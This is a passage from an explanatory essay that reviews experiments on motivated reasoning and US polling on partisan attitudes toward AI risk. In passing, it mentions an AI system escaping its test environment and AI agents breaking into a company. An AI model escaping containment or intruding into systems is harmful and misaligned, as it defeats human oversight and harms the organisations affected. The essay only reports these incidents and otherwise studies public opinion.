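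It is difficult to observe the effect of motive separately from that of prior belief. One of Thaler's questions told participants that the rate of murder and manslaughter in the United States was 54 per million in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the rate in 2016, when he was about to leave office. Republicans would presumably prefer a high answer and Democrats a low one. Each participant gave a guess that she thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. If she guessed 50, she then saw either a message that the answer was greater than 50 or a message that it was less. The message came at random from either True News, which was always correct, or Fake News, which was always false. She had to estimate the chance that it came from True News.

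By her own account, the answer is as likely to be above 50 as below it. True News would tell her "greater" if the answer is above 50, and Fake News would tell her "greater" if it is below 50, so she should think both sources are equally likely to send that message. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, its logarithm is zero, and the middle term disappears. This is true whatever she guessed, so her existing opinion about crime under Obama no longer matters. It is also true if she tends to underreact to evidence, since a fraction of zero is zero. If she trusts "greater" more than "less", only the motive term remains to explain it.

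Thaler ran the experiment in June 2018 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. He kept the 987 people who passed his attention checks, and most of the analysis covers the 897 of them who preferred one party to the other. Participants answered questions on nine political topics, including refugees and crime, gun laws, climate change and racial discrimination in hiring. To encourage honesty, accurate answers improved their chance of winning a $10 bonus.

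On average, participants thought messages that favoured their party were 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that went against it (standard error 0.6). The difference was clear in eight of the nine topics when each was analysed separately. It was about 4 points among people who rated the two parties almost equally, and the estimates imply about 14 points for someone who gave one party the highest possible rating and the other the lowest. Participants also answered neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. Their trust in messages about these questions fell between their trust in the other two kinds, so they seem to have both overtrusted welcome messages and undertrusted unwelcome ones.

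The participants also trusted Fake News more than True News, by 6 points. When a person's guess is too high, the Fake News message says the answer is even higher. Thaler reasoned that people's errors partly reflect earlier motivated reasoning, so someone whose guess is too high is more likely to want the answer to be high, and so to trust that message. On neutral questions, participants did not trust Fake News more.

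Half the participants could revise their guesses afterwards. Although the messages contained no information, these participants followed the ones that suited their party more often than the ones that didn't. Their guesses also became more polarized, moving away from the average guess more often than towards it.

Thaler considers several other explanations. Some people may have misunderstood Fake News as a source that is right half the time, but its messages would still be uninformative under that reading. Others may have wanted to cheer for their party without believing what they reported, but then their first guesses should already have favoured the party, and they would have had no reason to shift further when revising them. It is harder to exclude the possibility that people first guessed hastily and would have favoured their party more after further thought, which the second screen merely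 prompted. However, they did not spend longer on congenial messages than on uncongenial ones (14.6 seconds against 14.8). Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new people and confirmed the main results.

This is the cleanest evidence that a wish can affect how ordinary people weigh political information. But the 9 points are the effect of a preference when people have nothing else to go on, and nobody outside an experiment receives news that way. Someone who reads about an AI system that broke out of its test environment can also consider the technical details and the source's reputation, which are both informative.

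### Learning the party's position and having to argue

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, wanted a test that would work with normal political arguments. They used another consequence of Bayes' rule, that the order in which a person receives information doesn't affect her final belief. A motive can make the order matter, because she can read the arguments selectively if she already knows which side she is on, but not if she learns it only after reading them.

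In Little and Nunnari's first experiment, 1,500 Americans considered six real proposals that states had voted on, such as a plan for ranked-choice voting in Colorado. The researchers chose proposals with supporters and opponents in both parties, so they could truthfully show one participant two Democrats in favour and two Republicans against, and show another the reverse. Each participant also read a short argument for or against the proposal, and the researchers varied whether this came before or after the politicians' names.

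Participants behaved in ways usually attributed to motivated reasoning. They rated arguments that agreed with their first opinion about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. Support from their own party's politicians made them roughly 12 points more likely to vote for a proposal, over twice the effect of reading an argument in its favour. But if they had read the arguments in a partisan way, the endorsement should have had a larger effect when it came before the arguments. The estimated difference was slightly negative, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 1 point. Participants also did not remember more of the arguments that suited their party. A person who thinks her party usually supports good laws would behave this way, because she would treat its endorsement as information.

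In the second experiment, another 1,500 people considered three of the proposals without learning anything about the parties. Each had to write an argument for or against, as assigned, and could win a bonus for being persuasive. Everyone read four short pieces of information, but some learned their side before reading and others afterwards.

This time the order mattered. Among participants who learned their side late, those assigned to argue for the proposal were about 7 points more likely to support it than those assigned to argue against it. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12 points. The first 7 points need not involve biased reading, since defending a view in writing may persuade people of it, or they may want to seem consistent. The additional 4.7 points are harder to explain without biased reading. The views of participants who knew their side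 also diverged while they were still reading, before anyone had written anything, and this accounts for about half of the order effect. Little and Nunnari had not planned that analysis and call it suggestive. They again found no clear sign that people better remembered facts that suited their side.

The first result contradicts Thaler's less than it may seem to. He asked about crime, race and refugees, and Americans already knew what their side would like to be true about those topics. Few of them probably had feelings about Colorado's voting system. Little and Nunnari needed neutral proposals because nobody would believe a random endorsement on abortion, so their experiment can't show what happens on issues where party loyalty is strongest. The test also depends on people not reconsidering what they have already read. A loyal Republican who read an argument, then learned that Democrats liked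 it, and only then decided it was worthless would produce no order effect.

Little and Nunnari suspect that research on motivated reasoning has focused too much on voters, who mostly watch politics, and too little on politicians and activists, who argue about it for a living. If arguing brings out the bias, the people most at risk in the dispute over AI are those who publicly defend a position, whether they warn of disaster or ridicule the warnings. However, these experiments did not include any such professionals, and writing for a few minutes to earn a bonus puts less pressure on people than a career spent defending a position.

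### Hostility

Kim also tried to change people's motives instead of their evidence, by making some of them angrier at the other party. The subject was the growth of health costs under the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law that Obama signed. Kim chose costs because Democrats and Republicans considered them equally important, so a difference in values was unlikely to explain a difference in reactions.

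The first experiment did not manipulate participants' feelings. About 1,500 people read an article claiming that the law was raising costs, an article claiming that it was slowing their rise, or something unrelated. Members of both parties moved in the direction of the evidence, even when it was unwelcome, and on average the articles brought the parties' attitudes about 4 percentage points closer together. Weak evidence moved people less than strong evidence but did not make them more partisan. This counts against a prediction drawn from Kunda's account, that people resist evidence more when it is easier to dispute. Kim questioned some of the same people about 80 and 160 days later. Most of the effect had gone by then, and people had forgotten welcome information just as readily as unwelcome information.

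The second experiment, with 4,506 people in August 2018, began with a writing task. Kim asked some participants to explain what dissatisfied them about their own party, and others to explain why they preferred it and what they disliked about the other one. The second prompt widened the gap between participants' feelings towards the two parties by 6 or 7 points out of 100. Participants then read about health costs in either a civil version or one that gave the same facts but added insults, such as calling Republicans in Washington "idiotic".

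In the calm condition, where people had criticised their own party and read a civil article, congenial information shifted their attitude to the law by 4 points and uncongenial information shifted it by 6. In the hostile conditions, the figures were 7 and 3. Reading the same facts pushed Democrats and Republicans about 5 points further apart in the hostile conditions but brought them slightly closer in the calm one. A civil article in favour of the law shifted some Republicans by 6 points but did not move others, who differed only in having just written about what was wrong with Democrats.

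The writing task gives better evidence of motive than the insults do, because even a reader with no stake might reasonably trust a rude author less. The task gave no information about health costs and did not change who wrote the article. But it did make people recall things about the parties, some of which may have been relevant. Everyone except independents did one of the two writing tasks, so this experiment alone can't show whether hostility increased the bias or self-criticism reduced it. People in the first experiment had done neither task and behaved much like the calm group, which suggests that hostility increased the bias. Kim did not follow up with the people who did the writing tasks, so nobody knows whether the extra disagreement lasted.

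Kim's result would explain why opinions hardened among Taber and Lodge's students, who read heated campaign arguments, but not among Guess and Coppock's participants.

### Teams and enemies

Democrats and Republicans have spent years reading different things, so an experimenter can never be sure of having removed the differences in what they know. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, avoided this problem by creating new groups. They gave Americans a fake personality test, then randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Because assignment was random, members of the two teams should on average have known the same amount about both countries before the experiment. Participants then judged whether statements were true. Some statements were flattering to Spain, such as the claim that it has produced more Nobel Prize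 winners than Greece, and others were flattering to Greece.

The researchers measured how well people told true statements from false ones, and separately measured their threshold for believing any statement. A person with a low threshold accepts many statements, both true and false. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* reports that people lowered the threshold for statements that favoured their team and raised it for statements that favoured the other. Hubeny told the association that if bias remains after differences in prior belief are gone, motivation is probably the cause.

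The quiz experiment shows that belonging to a group can tip people's judgment even when they don't differ in knowledge. But most Americans know very little about Spanish and Greek Nobel laureates, and people who are guessing have nothing to lose by favouring their own group. The experiment doesn't establish how much group membership tips the judgment of someone who knows the subject.

Group conflict can also affect beliefs without affecting how anyone reads evidence. *Us vs Them* (Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini, 2026) surveyed 12,960 Americans without giving them any news. The survey covered ten economic and cultural issues, four of which were questions of fact, such as how much income inequality had grown or how often immigrants commit crimes. Respondents also chose, from a list, the group that they and people like them found most threatening. The economic list included billionaires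 who evade taxes, trade union activists and people too lazy to work, and the cultural list included evangelicals and supporters of Black Lives Matter. Some respondents chose the threatening group only after giving their opinions, while others chose it first and described the people on each side, which put the conflict in their minds as they answered.

Prompting people to think about the conflict beforehand increased disagreement between the opposing groups by 8 to 35 per cent of its original level, depending on the issue. It also changed who disagreed with whom. People who were economically progressive and culturally conservative, or the reverse, could move towards either camp depending on which conflict the researchers had brought up. The results held among independent voters, so reminding people of their party does not seem to explain them.

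Gennaioli and colleagues offer an alternative to theories of motivated belief, in which a person who is thinking about a conflict identifies with one side and takes on an exaggerated form of its typical opinions. This can happen without her receiving any news to distort. That makes it risky to infer motivated reasoning from a poll in which two groups disagree about the facts. A pollster who had just asked people about billionaires would find them more divided than one who had asked about animals, the topic the researchers used for their comparison group.

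### Whether people are avoiding discomfort

A common explanation for motivated reasoning is that people reject unwelcome facts to feel better. Kiil (2026), in *Motivated Political Reasoning*, tested this with three surveys of more than 4,100 Danish voters about immigration (described in Petrova, 2026, *New research challenges a major theory about political bias*). In the first survey, people were about 31 percentage points more likely to believe a claim that suited their politics than one that didn't. If they were protecting themselves from discomfort, people who tolerate unpleasant feelings well should have shown a smaller gap, but they didn't.

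In an experiment in the second survey, half the participants listened to a recording that taught them to notice unpleasant sensations and stop struggling against them. All participants then judged true facts that contradicted their views on immigration. The facts came from Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, which should have reduced suspicion about the source. The recording made people more accepting of their feelings at that moment, but no more willing to believe the facts. Kiil also found in the third survey that people who habitually reinterpret upsetting situations to make them less upsetting were slightly less partisan than others, even though they ought to be good at explaining away bad news.

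These results weaken one account of the motive but not others. In Kahan's theory, the motive is to avoid losing friends, and a person can protect her standing among them without feeling any distress. People may also like or dislike a claim before they have consciously thought about it, in which case an exercise in accepting feelings would come too late.

### How much of the gap is motive

These studies measured different things on different scales, so they don't give a single percentage for the effect of motive. But motive accounts for much less than the full difference between how people treat welcome and unwelcome evidence. Kiil's 31-point difference also includes the effects of what Danes of the left and right have separately learned about immigration and what they think of each other's politicians. In experiments that removed such differences or held them constant, the remaining difference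 was usually between zero and about 10 points.

Thaler's result gives a rough idea of what a bias of that size does. His participants put the chance of True News at about 62 per cent for congenial messages and 53 per cent for uncongenial ones, or odds of 1.6 to 1 and 1.1 to 1. Their preferences had about the same effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 in the direction they liked. Suppose the first of the two invented readers also wants to hear that AI is dangerous, the second wants to hear that it isn't, and each has a bias of this strength. After the company's report they would be at about 83 and 36 per cent, instead of 80 and 40, so the gap between them would grow from 40 points to 47. Nearly all of that gap would still come from their disagreement about when companies publish alarming reports. If they had agreed about that, the gap would have been small and due entirely to motive.

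Small biases might accumulate. Ten uninformative messages, each multiplying the odds by 1.2 in the same direction, would move a reader from 50 to 86 per cent. It is unclear whether this happens outside the laboratory, since most of a single article's effect on Kim's first participants had faded within 80 days, on both sides.

The experiments also can't detect a motive that shaped a person's prior belief years earlier. The second reader thinks that companies hide real dangers. He may have learned this from the history of tobacco and asbestos, or he may have adopted it because it let him go on dismissing warnings about AI. Either way, he would now respond to the report in the same way. Little and Nunnari accept that almost no experiment could find a motive that affects only a person's prior. They think such a motive does less harm in the long run, though, because people who weigh new evidence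 properly should come to agree once they have seen enough of it.

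## Experiments on how people read evidence about AI

In *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, Hemesath and Tepe (2025) applied the table task from gun-control research to AI in two preregistered experiments with German adults. In the first, they asked 1,692 people about parking permits. In the second, they asked 2,464 people about self-driving cars and about forecasts of whether prisoners would reoffend.

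In the parking experiment, participants read about a survey of residents who had recently applied for a permit. Clerks had processed some of the applications and an AI system had processed the others. One version of the results looked like this (participants again saw only the four counts):

| | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Total | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 348 | 98 | 446 | 78% |
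| AI | 202 | 41 | 243 | 83% |

Participants had to decide whether the AI or the clerks had the better ratings. As with the gun ban, the raw counts are misleading, because the clerks satisfied more people but the AI satisfied a larger share. Another group saw the same counts with the rows swapped, so that the clerks satisfied the larger share.

Two more groups, which Hemesath and Tepe call the placebo groups, saw the same numbers labeled "Municipality A" and "Municipality B". A person's feelings about AI shouldn't affect how she compares two unnamed towns. If people who like AI and people who dislike it had answered differently here, the cause would have to be some other difference between them, such as their skill with numbers.

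Hemesath and Tepe used the same numbers for the cars as in the gun-ban table. In one version, conventional cars had a life-threatening fault on 25 per cent of test drives and self-driving cars on 16 per cent. The reoffending table had the same counts as the parking table. It showed how many times psychiatrists, or a computer program using AI, had correctly predicted that a prisoner would stay out of trouble, and how many times the released prisoner had gone on to harm someone.

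Before showing participants a table, Hemesath and Tepe measured their attitudes to AI with a standard questionnaire. It scores positive attitudes, such as finding AI useful or exciting, separately from negative ones, such as finding it sinister or expecting it to make errors. They then scored how congenial the correct answer was to each person, from 0 to 1, using the person's positive score if the AI had done better and the negative score if the humans had.

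### Permits, cars and prisoners

In the placebo groups for parking permits, attitudes to AI made no difference to whether people chose the correct answer. When the table mentioned AI, people who found the correct answer most congenial were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose it than the placebo groups, and those who found it least congenial were over 20 points less likely. The effect for self-driving cars was about as strong.

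For reoffending, people did worse than the placebo groups when the correct answer contradicted their attitude, but no better when it matched their attitude.

These effects are large, but the 20-point figures apply to people at the two ends of the scale. Somebody with mild feelings about AI would show much less bias. The score also combines enthusiasts who misread an unflattering table with sceptics who misread a flattering one, so it does not show which group made more mistakes.

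The results for views on regulation were much weaker. Hemesath and Tepe had written several statements about regulation, but people's answers to them were barely correlated, so the main analysis uses only the statement that the government should regulate AI more strictly. Agreement with this statement had no clear effect on how people read the parking table. For cars, it had a mild effect in the expected direction, but the placebo groups, which should have shown no effect, showed a slight one in the opposite direction. An unwelcome result clearly mattered only for reoffending, where it lowered the chance of a correct answer by up to 15 percentage points.

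The effects became considerably stronger when Hemesath and Tepe replaced the statement with one saying that each person should judge the benefits and drawbacks of AI for themselves. For reoffending, the bias now appeared in both directions. The two statements probably don't measure the same thing, since a person can want strict laws and still think that people should decide for themselves. It would be unwise to rely on a result that changes this much with the wording of one question.

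Hemesath and Tepe suggest that general attitudes mattered more because they are emotional and linked to personality and trust in other people. AI regulation, by contrast, had not become much of a party issue, so people had few cues from politicians about which answer their side would prefer. In these samples, people with more negative attitudes to AI were only moderately more likely to want stricter regulation (a correlation of 0.31).

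Participants answered correctly 52 per cent of the time for parking permits, 66 per cent for cars and 61 per cent for reoffending. There were two possible answers, so the parking group as a whole did hardly better than chance. Hemesath and Tepe compared people who answered quickly with people who took longer, to check whether careless participants explained the difference. The bias varied more with speed in the parking experiment than in the other one, though the general pattern was similar. Dividing people into thirds by how congenial the answer was, instead of fitting a smooth curve, also supported the main results.

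Hemesath and Tepe found no substantial differences in bias by age, gender, education or political ideology, although their samples were too small to rule out such differences. More educated people did better on the tables overall. These results do not support the idea that able people are the most biased, but Hemesath and Tepe did not test numeracy itself.

### Did they want the answer or expect it?

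Hemesath and Tepe describe motivated reasoning as existing beliefs getting in the way of reading evidence correctly. That definition also covers confirmation bias, which doesn't require wanting a particular conclusion. Their questionnaire also fails to separate beliefs from wishes, because it includes questions about both how people feel about AI and what they think it can do. A person who says that AI makes many errors is reporting a belief. If she then picks the clerks over the AI, she may simply have expected them to do better, rather than wanted them to. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand raised this objection to similar experiments on politics.

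The wording of the answers affects how the bias can be interpreted. In the car experiment, participants chose between saying that conventional cars are more reliable than self-driving ones and saying the reverse. A person with good reasons to distrust self-driving cars might sensibly keep her opinion after seeing one small table from an unfamiliar study. The parking question left less room for this because it asked which service had the better ratings, and the bias was just as large. But the parking group's answers were also close to chance, so many of its members were probably guessing, and people who guess tend to pick what they expect. The placebo groups show that mentioning AI caused the bias, but not whether it did so through people's wishes or their expectations.

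Hemesath and Tepe accept that participants may have treated the table as a signal from a source of uncertain quality instead of as a fact. They cite a model by Andrew Little in which people update their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires but give less weight to evidence that points to an unpleasant conclusion, and sometimes reject it completely. Hemesath and Tepe consider discounting evidence in this way less irrational than misreading the numbers. To test whether participants did this, they suggest attributing the same table to an independent scientific body for some participants and to a partisan think tank for others.

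The experiments have other limits. The data were invented, as participants learned at the end. All the participants were German, and Hemesath and Tepe think that Germans' caution about risk and relatively high trust in government may have strengthened the bias. The researchers dropped a fourth case, about AI that detects tumours in medical images, because they had accidentally reversed the values and labels in two of its tables. They measured attitudes rather than assigning them, so people who disliked AI may have differed from the others in unrecorded ways. The experiments did not test whether people were protecting their standing in a group.

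The subject matter was also fairly tame. A self-driving car that fails on a test drive can kill its passengers, but the claims that divide people most are about systems that escape human control, for which nobody has a table of successes and failures. (Real crash figures for self-driving cars raise their own problems, which come up with the incident records.)

### Articles that changed people's minds

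Readers have to work out the conclusion from a table themselves, whereas most other experiments on AI give people a text with a clear message and then measure their opinions.

In May 2024, researchers gave some Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, such as more accurate medical diagnoses and personal tuition. Others read an equally long article on the same topics that warned, for example, that students might stop learning to write. A comparison group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. The favourable article raised people's expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care and other areas of life by 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and the unfavourable one lowered them by 0.8. The unfavourable article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.2 points, while the favourable one did not measurably reduce it.

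Bingaman and colleagues had earlier found much smaller effects from single sentences. Support for developing AI was 59 per cent among people who read a hopeful sentence, 55 per cent among those who read one about dangers that could include the end of humanity, and 58 per cent among those who read neither. The longer articles in the later experiment may have had larger effects because they gave people reasons. But that experiment removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the comparison group had no article to read. The remaining article readers may therefore have been more patient than the comparison group, which makes the effects a little uncertain.

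Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages about AI's effect on the environment. Each of their 2,142 American participants read that AI could cut energy use in buildings, read that it might consume as much electricity as a whole country, or read nothing. People who read nothing rated AI's effect on the environment at about 9 on average, on a scale from −100 to 100. The favourable message raised the average by 21 points, and the unfavourable one lowered it by 29.

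People who read the unfavourable message also became about 11 points more pessimistic about what AI would do to humanity in general. Electricity use has little to do with most of AI's other possible effects on humanity, so some readers seem to have taken the message as a reason to think worse of AI as a whole. The favourable message had no such wider effect, but it was mainly about heating and cooling buildings, whereas the unfavourable one was about AI in general. The difference may therefore come from the texts rather than from greater sensitivity to bad news.

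Brodeur and colleagues told some readers that a message came from a scientist and others that it came from a news article. The source made almost no difference to what people believed. The unfavourable message lowered the environmental score by 28 points when it was credited to a scientist and by 30 when it was credited to the news. Neither source had an obvious political side or anything to sell, so the result is weak evidence of how people would treat the same claim from an AI company.

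These two experiments show that people's opinions of AI are easy to change, at least for a few minutes. But their main results don't separate people who already liked AI from people who didn't. An average can rise because everyone's opinion shifted a little, or because people who already agreed shifted a lot and the others ignored the message.

### The algorithmic boss

A longer experiment did separate them. In February 2023, researchers invited 2,375 American workers on Mechanical Turk to do paid tasks. In a first survey, the researchers asked whether the workers would support using algorithms instead of people for government decisions, such as where to send police patrols, who should get food stamps and which prisoners to parole. They also offered the workers two more jobs, one that paid $3 and a less impressive-sounding one that paid $1.

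Three days later, the workers learned which job they had been given. Some read that an algorithm had decided and others that a named member of staff had. In fact the choice was random, and everyone did the same work, reading eight expert comments and rating their tone. For some workers, seven of the comments praised AI and one criticised it. For others the proportions were reversed, and a third group read about fashion. Four to seven days after the task, the workers were sent a survey that appeared to come from a different employer and asked again about algorithms in government, and 1,502 people completed it.

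Having an algorithm as a boss had no detectable effect on workers' opinions about algorithms in government, even among those it had turned down for the better job. The workers did notice the algorithm. One complained that it couldn't know how he would perform, and those with an algorithmic boss were less satisfied and put in less effort. The workers may have seen no connection between a small online job and a decision about parole.

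The comments changed opinions, and the effect was still there days later. Workers who had read mostly favourable comments were 12 percentage points more likely than the fashion group to support using AI to decide where to enforce building laws, and those who had read mostly unfavourable ones were 8 points less likely. Opinions on using AI for parole and other punishments hardly changed, and most people had opposed it from the start.

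The researchers then split the workers at the middle of the first survey's scale into a more sceptical group and a more favourable one. Favourable comments made both groups more supportive of AI, to a similar degree. Unfavourable comments made the more favourable group less supportive but had little effect on the sceptics. Each set of comments included one that disagreed with the rest, which workers could have used to justify keeping their opinion, but there was no sign that they did.

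### Whether opposed readers moved in parallel

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, found a similar pattern in a much larger experiment, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. In late 2024 they showed most participants an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician about the effects of AI and automation on the economy. These participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue.

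Among people who saw no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by about 7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by about 3. The pessimistic statement also made people 12 percentage points more likely to mention job losses when explaining their view, and most of this increase came from people who had been optimistic. The reduction after the optimistic statement came entirely from people who had been pessimistic. On the whole, the statements weakened people's existing views.

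So people with opposite attitudes moved in the same direction, but often by different amounts. That is consistent with unbiased reading, because a reader who is already nearly certain has little distance left to move. (Survey questions can produce the same pattern for a duller reason. A pessimist who has already said that politicians should intervene can't say it any more strongly on a yes-or-no question.)

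This result is evidence against the idea that people ignore unwelcome information about AI, but, as with the death penalty experiments, it can't rule out a milder bias, giving that information too little weight. To detect the milder bias, an experimenter would have to know how much readers should have changed their beliefs, and there is no way to calculate this for a page of arguments about jobs. Thaler could detect it only because his messages should not have changed anyone's beliefs at all.

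Hemesath and Tepe's results are compatible with those of the other experiments. Hemesath and Tepe did not ask whether reading the tables changed anyone's opinion of AI, and the other experiments did not test whether people understood difficult evidence. An attitude may have the most influence when readers have to do the calculation themselves and can stop as soon as they reach an answer they like. An article in plain language gives them less opportunity to do that.

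Battiston and colleagues also found exceptions. They let people support an optimistic, a pessimistic or a balanced petition. Overall, the statements reduced the division between supporters of the optimistic and pessimistic petitions, partly because some people signed nothing. But the statements increased the division among people over 65 and people with negative feelings about technology. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

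### Catastrophe, parties and companies

Experiments on catastrophic risk have mostly tested which warnings get people's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages with 1,063 people. Warnings about existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity or its future, performed worst in every demographic group, while warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to get people involved. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death and that they find exponential growth hard to imagine. Only the first explanation would involve a motive, and a ranking of messages cannot show which is right.

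Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people remained concerned about AI's present harms even after reading apocalyptic warnings, according to Huber, writing for the University of Zurich. This is evidence against the common worry that talk of extinction makes people forget more immediate problems such as discrimination. Readers apparently did not treat the two concerns as rival positions, although people who argue about AI in public often do.

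Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups in which people found catastrophic risk more plausible after hearing about the Hugging Face incident. The firm had been looking for a way to move audiences from everyday worries about AI to support for regulation, and had not expected to need a real case of harm. This is weak evidence because the second round of groups introduced both the incident and a scripted admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and either could have made the difference.

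None of these studies tested identity-protective cognition, because none gave readers a group whose position they might want to defend. The politician in Battiston and colleagues' study had no party. Americans also seem less divided by party over AI regulation than over other policies, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. A direct test would tell some readers that a claim of harm came from a Democrat and others that the same claim came from a Republican. No experiment published in 2026 appears to have done this, or to have attributed one claim to different named AI companies, although a Harris poll covered by The Washington Times (2026) found that Republicans and Democrats regard some of these companies differently.

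The experiment closest to this topic is from April 2026 by Zhang (2026), who has published the data for *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*. The 635 participants, all Chinese adults, each received information about AI risks from one of six sources, including AI companies, governments, scientists and AI itself. Zhang measured how credible they found the information and how much they feared AI. An experiment like this can show whether people discount a warning from the industry, but not why, since a reader may have sound reasons to trust a scientist more than a company.

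A trial registered as *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, which is due to run until November 2026, comes closer to assigning participants a motive. Participants first report what they expect AI to do, and the researchers then randomly vary which identity they reflect on, such as their economic identity. But the main outcome is how participants divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different consequences of AI. Donations could change because participants care more about a problem, even if they think it is just as likely as before.

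## Surveys of the public and the growth of a party divide

Americans can protect their group's position on AI only if the group has one. Political parties are the most obvious groups to consider, although the experiments on AI mostly left them out. If fear of AI had become a mark of party membership, the two parties' supporters would hold clearly different views, most people would know which view went with which party, and people who disagreed with their own party's view would risk disapproval from their friends. Polls measure the difference in views directly and give some clues about whether people know where their party stands, but they rarely cover disapproval from friends.

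### How the parties changed places

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Its report *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) gives the answers by party, counting independents with the party they lean towards. The share of Democrats more concerned than excited rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 46 per cent in 2023 and 51 per cent in June 2025. Among Republicans, the share fell by 9 points between 2023 and June 2025, to 50 per cent.

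Republicans were about 13 points more worried about AI than Democrats in 2023, but by 2025 the parties were level. Democrats had grown more worried and Republicans less, so the 2025 figures alone could reflect two trends about to cross as easily as a country united by AI.

Later polls suggest that liberals have become more worried than conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI might end humanity. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61 per cent for liberals but was almost unchanged for conservatives, at 44 per cent.

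Concern about AI's effect on the environment changed in a similar way. According to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, the Associated Press found in September 2026 that about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about it, up from about half in 2025. About four in ten Republicans were highly concerned. In 2025 the gap between the parties was only 13 points, smaller than for any other industry in the survey described in EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*. If the two surveys are comparable, Republicans' concern barely changed on this question either.

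Democrats now fear AI more than Republicans do, but they were once more supportive of developing it. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe that found this earlier difference.

### The size of the gap in 2026

By early 2026, Democrats viewed AI more negatively than Republicans did. Newsmax reported that in an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken around the beginning of March, 56 per cent of Democrats viewed AI negatively and 20 per cent positively, while Republicans split evenly, with 33 per cent on each side. Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 49 per cent of Democrats and 28 per cent of Republicans said they were "very concerned" about AI.

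In the Quinnipiac poll, the gap shrinks from 21 points to 11 if one also counts people who were only somewhat concerned, which brings the totals to 89 per cent of Democrats and 78 per cent of Republicans. In July the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found almost no difference in the share who thought AI at least somewhat risky for society (85 per cent of Democrats and 84 per cent of Republicans). In September YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a much larger gap in the share who called the risks "very serious" (53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans). Most people in both parties worry about AI, but Democrats worry more intensely. A writer can therefore make the public look divided or united by choosing whether to include the milder answers.

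Results from different pollsters are also weak evidence of a trend. Three pollsters asked in 2026 whether AI was developing too fast. In January, 59 per cent said yes in a Fox News poll, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May, 71 per cent said yes in a YouGov poll (YouGov, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent said yes in a late September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC. The Associated Press runs this polling centre with NORC, the University of Chicago's research organisation.

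Differences in how pollsters recruit people and word their questions could alone produce the swings in these figures. Read as one series, the figures would mean that alarm rose by 12 points in the spring, then fell by 7 over a summer in which AI agents broke into a company. The party gap would have grown from 9 points in May (77 per cent of Democrats, 68 of Republicans) to 22 in September (76 and 54), entirely because Republicans became less alarmed. These changes may be real, but Our World in Data warns that comparable long-run data on AI opinion is rare, because most surveys are snapshots.

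It is safer to compare several questions put to one sample. ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults on 9–13 October 2026, putting some questions to half of them. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives these results:

| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk that AI increases economic inequality | 66% | 36% | 30 |
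| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 80% | 54% | 26 |
| Opposed to a new data center in their community | 81% | 58% | 23 |
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| High risk that people can't make decisions without AI | 68% | 55% | 13 |

The gap between the parties is largest on economic inequality, which they argued about long before people worried about AI, and smallest on whether people will lose the ability to decide things for themselves, which neither party has made its own issue. Labow describes a similar pattern in the AP-NORC poll. Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to say the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation, but they differed more over environmental harm and competition with other countries. About eight in ten adults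 wanted human control to be a high priority.

Much of the partisanship in these answers therefore seems to come from older disputes that AI touches on. The same pattern appears in Georgia. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) surveyed 1,000 likely voters there in October, and 82 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans wanted the government to do more to regulate AI. The parties differed more over data centers, which raise familiar arguments about pollution and growth, with 79 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans opposed to building more.

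### Agreeing on the danger and differing on the remedy

Some of the party divide is not about the evidence. In mid-September the research firm Public First asked 2,064 adults for Politico how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and grouped the answers by 2024 vote. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent on each side thought this almost certain. A further 26 per cent on the left and 17 per cent on the right saw a significant risk, and roughly equal shares saw a moderate one. In total, 72 per cent on the left and 61 per cent on the right saw at least a moderate risk.

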